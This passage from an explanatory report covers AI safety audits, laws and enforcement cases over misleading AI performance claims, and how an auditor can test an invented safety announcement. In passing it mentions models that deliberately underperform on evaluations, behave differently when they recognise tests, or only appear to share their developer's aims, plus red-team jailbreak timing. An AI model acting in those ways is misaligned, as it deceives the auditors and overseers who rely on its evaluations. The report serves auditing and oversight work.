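3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump told reporters that it was morally binding.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a later White House statement that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same day.

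Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The January standards are internal, and the published commitments don't specify a failure rate or test method that the standards must include.

The Accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might have helped to design the controls it now assesses, or might agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the largest risks. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that without rules, firms that do the work properly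 can lose business to firms that don't. The gap they describe is real, though both writers work in the audit industry and could gain from stricter requirements.

The scope of an external audit matters particularly for numbers. Suppose a developer reports no failures in 10,000 tests. One auditor might confirm only that the developer ran the tests and that its grader flagged no failures. Another might write new prompts and have people reread a sample of the replies that passed. In either case, the developer could say that an external auditor had reviewed the figure, but only the second audit could reveal a grader that misses most failures.

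### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its full requirements apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use to decide when a model's abilities are dangerous. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

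The law leaves the thresholds and test methods to the developer, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. It defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A developer could break this law by publishing an invented result such as "no help with biological weapons in 10,000 tests", but an invented rate of factual errors would generally be a matter for consumer law instead.

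New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach of requiring developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, and it likewise has no required score. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

### Technical standards and official guidance

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to choose and use formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust, from stating the property to interpreting the result. It leaves the user to choose the radius, which is the size of the input changes the proof must cover. A company could therefore follow the standard and prove robustness only to changes far too small to matter in use. A claim to have followed it is informative only if the company also states the property it proved and the set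 of inputs the proof covers.

Aviation shows what a more specific requirement might look like. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a study of formal methods for certifying machine learning. Their example was a small network that uses sensor data from an aircraft part to estimate the part's remaining useful life. They examined how stable the network is under small changes to the input. They also examined a property closer to the engineering, that the estimated life should not go up when the signs of wear get worse.

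A proof of the second property covers a mistake that a maintenance engineer would recognise and could assess without knowing how many parameters the network has. The study explored how such proofs could support certification, but it was not a regulation and set no general threshold.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, NIST AI 800-2. It covers choosing a benchmark that suits the evaluation's purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and sets no passing score, but a buyer can make its practices binding on a seller by writing them into a contract.

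Researchers have made the most progress in standardizing the exact statement of a property. The first version of VNN-LIB, the file format for properties in the verification competition, had no well-defined syntax. Ladner and colleagues explain that each team had to write its own program to read the files, and the tools accepted subtly different versions of the format. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made readers for several programming languages. Unlike the first version, it can also express properties that involve more than one network.

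The organisers have also published their evaluation platform, so outsiders can run the same tests on their own machines. No law requires any of this, but a regulator that wanted checkable claims about small networks could ask for the network, the property in this format and the verifier's settings, and then repeat the run.

### A hallucination rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement the model made up. After an investigation, the Texas attorney general alleged that the company's metrics were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024.

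Supporting a rate below one severe hallucination per 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent checks with no severe hallucinations, by the rule of three. The meaning of the rate also depends on what the company counts. If the rate is per summary, a hospital that produces 100,000 summaries a year should expect less than one severe hallucination. If it is per statement and each summary contains 20 statements, the same hospital could expect up to 20. A narrower definition of "severe" would lower the rate without any change to the software.

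The settlement included no fine, but for five years Pieces must either explain what any metric it advertises means and how it calculated that metric, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. The state did not set a maximum hallucination rate, so Pieces may advertise a high or low rate if it meets these conditions.

### 98% accuracy and millions of faces

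Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, alleged that the tool's model had been trained only to classify academic writing. Independent testing put its accuracy on general text at 53%, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss when half the texts are AI-written.

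The FTC's case depended on which texts the accuracy figure covered. Even if a detector is 98% accurate on academic papers, that figure gives a teacher or website owner no reason to trust it on blog posts. A detector would misjudge 20 of 1,000 blog posts at 98% accuracy and 470 at 53%. Some of those errors would be false accusations against people who had written their own work.

The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and send the FTC compliance reports. It did not have to pay a fine. The order is stricter than the Texas settlement in one respect, because explaining how the company calculated a number is not enough if the evidence doesn't support the claim.

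In an earlier FTC case, from December 2024, IntelliVision had claimed to have trained its facial recognition software on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the images showed about 100,000 different people, and the company had used technology to create variants of them. Counting variants inflates the total in the same way as filling 100 prompt templates with 100 requests each, but here the total described training data. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for its claims of top accuracy and no racial or gender bias. The order requires the company to have competent testing behind such claims and to keep records of how many images and how many different people the tests included.

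These cases came after the companies had used the numbers to sell their products, and the remedies mostly govern future advertising. The claims about all three products were also fairly easy for an outsider to test. A claim that a model will not help with a rare catastrophe is much harder for a consumer agency to disprove.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine such claims before anyone relies on them. Their proposal, led by the research institute AVERI, would label each audit with one of four AI Assurance Levels. The level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, so an audit could receive a high level even if it found that a company's safeguards were very poor.

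| Level | Length | Main access | Example of what an auditor could conclude | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | weeks to a few months | queries to several versions of the model, a few internal documents | three weeks of testing found no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | at least several months | some model internals, test logs, interviews with staff | the auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release rules | $1 million or more |
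| 3, high | several years | all models, training data and decisions | the company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | continuous | tamper-evident logs and checks of the hardware itself | the company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | several million dollars a year |

Auditors would treat a claim of 10,000 tests without a failure quite differently depending on the level. At level 1, the auditor runs a separate set of tests but takes most of the company's statements on trust. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, checks whether the company picked favourable results from a larger set, and investigates whether the model deliberately underperforms. The auditor also checks that the tested model is the one in use by comparing their statistical signatures. A level 2 audit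 would catch careless work but could miss a determined effort to hide bad results. Only the two highest levels aim to detect deliberate deception.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They also want each certificate to name the model version and safety settings it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when these change in a way that matters.

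### Access, cost and who pays

Higher levels require access that companies have good reasons to restrict. An auditor who can copy a model's weights could leak them, and some documents contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or through secure computing environments. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried an environment that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems not in commercial use. At present, companies negotiate access contract by contract and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

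Cost is a smaller obstacle for the Accord's signatories than for a start-up, which might drop a product because it can't afford even a level 1 audit. The estimates in the table are also very uncertain, as the paper stresses. Mandatory audits could create a market for quick, cheap reports, so a rule that increased the number of audits might lower their average quality.

The hardest objection is that an auditor who depends on a developer for future work has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee for the present audit doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing before the 2008 crisis as a case where this led to rubber-stamping. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's revenue. An AI auditor whose only clients were the six Accord companies, each paying the same fee, would get about 17% of its revenue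 from each.

Insurers could pay for audits in place of the audited company, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, or regulators could fund audits from a levy on the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence about how well these alternatives work and did not choose between them, though they called for progress by the end of 2026. Their level 3 would require someone other than the audited company to pay. Because many experts own shares in AI developers, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

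Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could get more work if auditing increased. But the paper also acknowledges the limits of what these organisations do now. Most outside evaluators measure a model's abilities and tendencies and seldom confirm a specific claim by its developer, partly because developers' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to check.

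## How an auditor can work through a claim

An auditor can often make a vague claim checkable by following the same steps each time. The early steps need no special access, so a journalist or customer can do them too.

1. Rewrite the claim as one sentence that names the system, the property, the input set, the method and the assumptions.
2. Mark every part that the company has not supplied.
3. Convert the numbers to common units, such as failures per million uses.
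4. Find the denominator, meaning how many inputs the company tried, and what it excluded.
5. Ask what the method took for granted.
6. Choose a random sample of the results and rerun it.
7. Check that the version in use is the version that the company examined.
8. Name the hazard that the result bears on.

Here is an invented announcement from a company that does not exist:

> "Our 2-billion-parameter vision-language system is verified to radius 1.0, covers all 12 hazard categories and passed 10,000 tests with no critical failure."

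A vision-language system takes an image and some text and writes a reply. The announcement can't be written as one sentence with five parts, because it combines three claims that may be about different systems.

| Part | "Verified to radius 1.0" | "Covers all 12 hazard categories" | "Passed 10,000 tests with no critical failure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | missing | missing | missing (with or without a content filter?) |
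| Property | missing (what stays the same?) | missing | "no critical failure", undefined |
| Input set | changes up to 1.0, with no norm, scale or list of images | 12 unnamed categories | 10,000 tests of unknown origin |
| Method | proof or statistical estimate | missing | tests with an unnamed grader |
| Assumptions | missing | missing | missing |

The 2 billion parameter count does not fill any of these gaps. Vision-language systems usually combine an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, with a language model, which writes the reply. The count probably includes both, but the company may have verified only the encoder.

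### What "radius 1.0" can refer to

If the company did verify the whole system, it probably used randomized smoothing, which needs no access to the model's internals. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, researchers keep the text fixed, make many copies of the image with random noise added, and run the model on each. A second model then labels each reply harmful or harmless. If a large enough majority is harmless, the standard smoothing formula gives a radius within which no change to the image can overturn that majority.

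The researchers tried this on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, using harmful requests from an earlier study of attacks through images. They plot results for four of the requests, one of which received no certificate because the model mostly gave harmful replies. The auditor should therefore ask how many pairs of image and request the company tried and how many reached 1.0, since a single success would fit the wording of the announcement.

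The auditor next checks the units. If the company means an L2 radius with pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the certificate covers only a one-level change to a single value in the whole image.

An auditor can also use the settings to rule out a claim. With σ at 0.5, as in the LLaVA experiment, a radius of 1.0 requires evidence that about 97.7% of the replies are harmless. With 100 noisy copies, even a unanimous vote can't support a radius above about 0.75. A thousand copies can be enough, but processing them took about 38 seconds on four A100 chips, compared with about 1.6 seconds for 50 copies or fewer. If the product replies in two seconds, the auditor has good reason to ask whether the certificate applies to a research version that customers never use.

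Even with the smoothed version, nearly half of the individual replies could be harmful at the edge of the certified radius, because the guarantee covers only the majority.

The proof also assumes that the labelling model mistakes harmful replies for harmless ones as often as the reverse. If it instead misses half of the harmful replies and never flags a harmless one, it will label 80% of the replies harmless when only 60% are. The calculated radius will then be about 0.42, which is correct for the labels, but the correct radius for the replies themselves is about 0.13.

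### Twelve categories, mostly in text

The number 12 probably comes from AILuminate, a widely supported safety benchmark. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, privacy and specialised advice. The official test has 1,000 prompts for each category, or 12,000 in total, so a company that ran 10,000 tests did not run all of it.

The benchmark uses single English text prompts. They imitate naive users and users who know a few simple tricks, but not expert attackers. Ghosh and colleagues say expert attackers would get unsafe replies substantially more often. When MLCommons, the nonprofit that runs AILuminate, tests resistance to jailbreaks, it uses a separate set of prompts for systems that also read images. Covering all 12 categories in text therefore doesn't show that the company tested any of them with images.

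Images can create hazards that text alone doesn't. In a pilot study covering only four hazard categories, Ghosh's team paired the question "Should I drink this?" with a picture of a bleach bottle. Commercial systems gave unsafe replies less than 1% of the time, and open systems up to 14% of the time. Some open systems seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the request, so they could become less safe as they get better at reading pictures.

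### Ten thousand tests

If 10,000 independent tests produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate for all categories combined. If the tests were spread evenly, each category would get about 833 prompts and have its own bound of 0.36%. If the company ran only 50 tests on weapons of mass destruction, the bound for that category would be about 6%.

The auditor should also be somewhat suspicious of a perfect score. AILuminate gives its top grade, Excellent, to systems with unsafe replies to at most 0.1% of prompts. MLCommons tested 39 systems for version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, and none earned that grade even on prompts without jailbreaks. Newer systems may do better, but the auditor should still find out what the company means by "critical".

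Suppose the company now opens its files, and they show 1,000 different requests, each in ten wordings, all in English text. An automatic grader sorted the failures into minor, major and critical, and found 37 major ones and no critical ones. The company left out another 200 runs that produced no usable reply. Ghosh and colleagues list multiplying prompts through small changes as one way a benchmark can mislead, and their remedy is to state the number of original prompts and templates. Here that number is 1,000, which gives a cautious upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of critical failures.

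The auditor draws 300 passed replies at random, has people read them and finds no critical failures. This supports a bound of only 1%, so the grader could have missed up to about 100 critical failures among the 10,000 replies. The auditor can learn more with less work by testing the grader directly on 200 replies that people have already labelled critical. The grader catches 180 of them. If it catches the same share in the company's tests, the bound of 0.3% rises to about 0.33%.

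Random selection matters because a company that picks the sample can avoid its worst records. If 5% of the stored results were wrong, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The auditor should also write some new prompts, since the company may have trained the model on the old ones.

### The version on sale and the strongest sentences

AILuminate's rules require an advertised system to have the same weights, safety features and system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation) as the tested system. A company that adds a new system prompt must present the product as untested. An auditor can compare digital fingerprints of the files and check the filter settings.

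In the invented case, the company tested version 2.3 with its content filter on, but business customers can turn the filter off. The certificates came from a smoothed version that nobody outside the company uses. It tried 500 pairs of image and request, and 410 reached a radius of 1.0. The strongest accurate statement therefore needs two sentences, one for each system:

> Tests of version 2.3, with its content filter on, used 10,000 English text prompts (1,000 requests from 12 hazard categories, each worded ten ways). A grader that catches about 90% of critical failures found no critical failures and 37 major ones. Another 200 runs gave no usable reply.

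> This result is for a research version of the model, which averages over noisy images and is not the version customers receive. For 410 of 500 pairs of an image and a harmful request, it is certified to keep a majority of replies labelled harmless under any image change of L2 length up to 1.0, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the text unchanged. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of error.

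The first sentence omits the 0.33% bound because the company wrote the requests itself, and nobody knows how closely they resemble real ones. It also omits the parameter count because neither result depends on it.

The text tests apply to people who ask for harmful help in plain English. The certificates apply to faint changes to an image. That is a narrow hazard here, because someone who uploads an image to break the model's refusals doesn't need to hide the changes. Neither result covers long conversations or ordinary photographs like the one of the bleach bottle.

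Without the files, the auditor could write only that the company reports 10,000 tests and counted no failure that it calls critical.

### Ranking the numbers

The table ranks common kinds of numbers by how much a reader can learn from them about how a system will behave. The order in the middle is debatable.

| Kind of number | What it tells a reader | Figures it needs beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Checked proof with a readable specification | the property holds for every input in the set, if the assumptions hold | specification in plain words, input set, assumptions, exact version, name of the checker |
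| Upper bound on failures for a stated population | the highest plausible failure rate in that kind of use | confidence level, number of independent tests, how the testers drew them, failures, grader's error rates |
| Certified accuracy | the share of inputs with a right answer that small changes cannot alter | norm, radius, pixel scale, clean accuracy, number of inputs, timeouts |
| Success rate of attackers who study the system | how well a defence holds up against a determined opponent | their skill, time, budget and access |
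| Failure rate on a fixed benchmark | how a model compares with others on the same prompts | results by category, grader's error rates, signs of leaked prompts or test awareness |
| Average certified radius | a mixture of how many inputs have protection and how much | certified accuracy at several radii, noise level, number of noisy copies |
| Share of a list covered | which topics the tests touched | the list itself, tests per item, results per item |
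| Number of tests or hours spent | how much work someone did | distinct templates, failures found, share of planted flaws found |
| Verified programs or lines of proof | the size of a proof project | specifications, assumptions, failed attempts |
| Parameter count | the size of the network | everything in the five-part claim |

The three kinds at the top establish different things, so none is best for every purpose. A proof over a whole region of aircraft states is very useful for a collision-avoidance network, where one wrong answer could be fatal. For a chatbot that gives tax advice to millions of people, nobody can write the specification for such a proof, and a bound on the rate of wrong answers is more useful.

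A number that is weak evidence on its own can become strong evidence when a company reports other figures with it. An auditor can use a count of 10,000 tests to set an upper bound on the failure rate if the company also shows that it drew the tests at random from real use and measured the grader's errors. Other figures can't strengthen a parameter count in this way, because they would supply all the useful information.

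### Safety cases

Even a number near the top of the table doesn't show that a system is safe enough to release. The developer also needs an argument that connects the number to the harm people worry about. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines a safety case as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. To build one, the writer starts with a top claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one.

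*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for a hypothetical developer's AI assistant. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk of a certain large-scale harm above a threshold. The main evidence is the time a red team needs to get harmful requests past the safeguards.

To see how such a figure can support the top claim, suppose each successful request takes the red team 30 hours and a harmful project needs 20 of them. The safeguards then add 600 hours of work. The developer estimates how many people would spend that long, how likely they would be to succeed, and how the result compares with a world without the assistant. Clymer and colleagues call this an uplift model. It relies partly on experts' judgements about attackers, so its output is much less certain than the measured hours.

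The 600 hours support the top claim only if several smaller claims are also true:

- The test requests are representative of what such people would ask.
- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than the ones in use.
- The members of the red team are, on average, more capable than the novices they stand in for, with competitive resources and good incentives.
- The model behaves in the test as it does in use.

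An auditor can challenge each of these separately. For example, if the model recognises the test and refuses more often, the hour count will be too high however carefully the red team recorded it. The figure can also go out of date, since someone might post a jailbreak that works for every request and cuts 600 hours to a few minutes. The example therefore requires the red team to keep searching after release, and the developer to forecast the risk a month ahead and act before the risk crosses the threshold.

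A proof, like a red-team result, can serve as evidence in a safety argument. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that patrols a nuclear store. It must slow down when radiation passes one limit and stop when it passes a higher one. They verified mathematical models of the robot with two sets of tools, then linked the results to an argument about its safety. When a specification or result changes, their software rewrites the affected part of the argument for one set of tools, but people must update the links for the other. The automatic rewriting helps with the version check because it prevents an outdated proof from being used to support a current claim without anyone noticing.

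Some safety engineers criticize safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that many safety cases for advanced AI base the claim that a model is safe on its developer having found no problem before release. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers reduced specific dangers throughout the design, and for which test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. They also warn of "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision somebody has already made.

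Their example starts from the goal that an AI system does not lead to catastrophe. It lists controls for two hazardous events, one of which is a model that only appears to share its developer's aims, during development, at release and afterwards. "No critical failure in 10,000 tests" could support one small claim in such an argument, but it couldn't replace the evidence about how the company built the system.

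Feakins and colleagues attribute a more basic objection to Greenblatt, that writing a safety case harms a developer's thinking and that developers should just collect evidence. They reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks from the start. The worry is still reasonable when one company writes the argument, chooses the evidence and decides whether it is good enough. This is a reason to have outsiders look for the weakest part of the argument.

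Developers have begun to adopt the idea. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

### What a company can keep secret

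A company may object that publishing all this would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. The objection is sound for some material. Attackers can use a list of successful jailbreaks, and a published test set can end up in training data. But most of the details missing from the invented announcement are safe to publish. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning the norm, the pixel scale, the definition of "critical" or the number of certificates that failed. Results by category are riskier to publish because they can show attackers where a model is weak, so a company might reasonably fix a serious gap before disclosing it.

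Benchmark designers often publish their method but keep parts of the test secret. MLCommons keeps the official prompts for its AILuminate benchmark confidential and releases a tenth of the practice set. It also withholds the specific attacks in its jailbreak benchmark. It conceals the exact make-up of AILuminate's grader because a developer could otherwise use the grader as a filter and get a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe. Outsiders therefore can't check the grader themselves and must trust MLCommons's account of its errors.

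*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it report the number of test items, the exact model version, the active safeguards, the uncertainty and the results that would have changed the conclusion. They can leave dangerous details out of the public report if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print a statement from that body. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details of their evaluations with such institutes.

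To give auditors confidential access, Brundage and colleagues suggest on-site work and limiting the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If some information is too sensitive even for them, an AI system could analyse or summarise it for the auditors. The public would get a shortened or redacted report, while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full version.

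Secrecy still limits what an auditor can conclude. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that below a minimum level of access, even a company's own auditors can offer only limited assurance. An auditor who has read just the testing policy can confirm only what the company intended to do. The auditor needs the logs to confirm that the 10,000 tests took place, and access to the model to confirm that they involved the product on sale. The public report should therefore list what the auditor examined and what the company withheld, which it can do without revealing any prompts.
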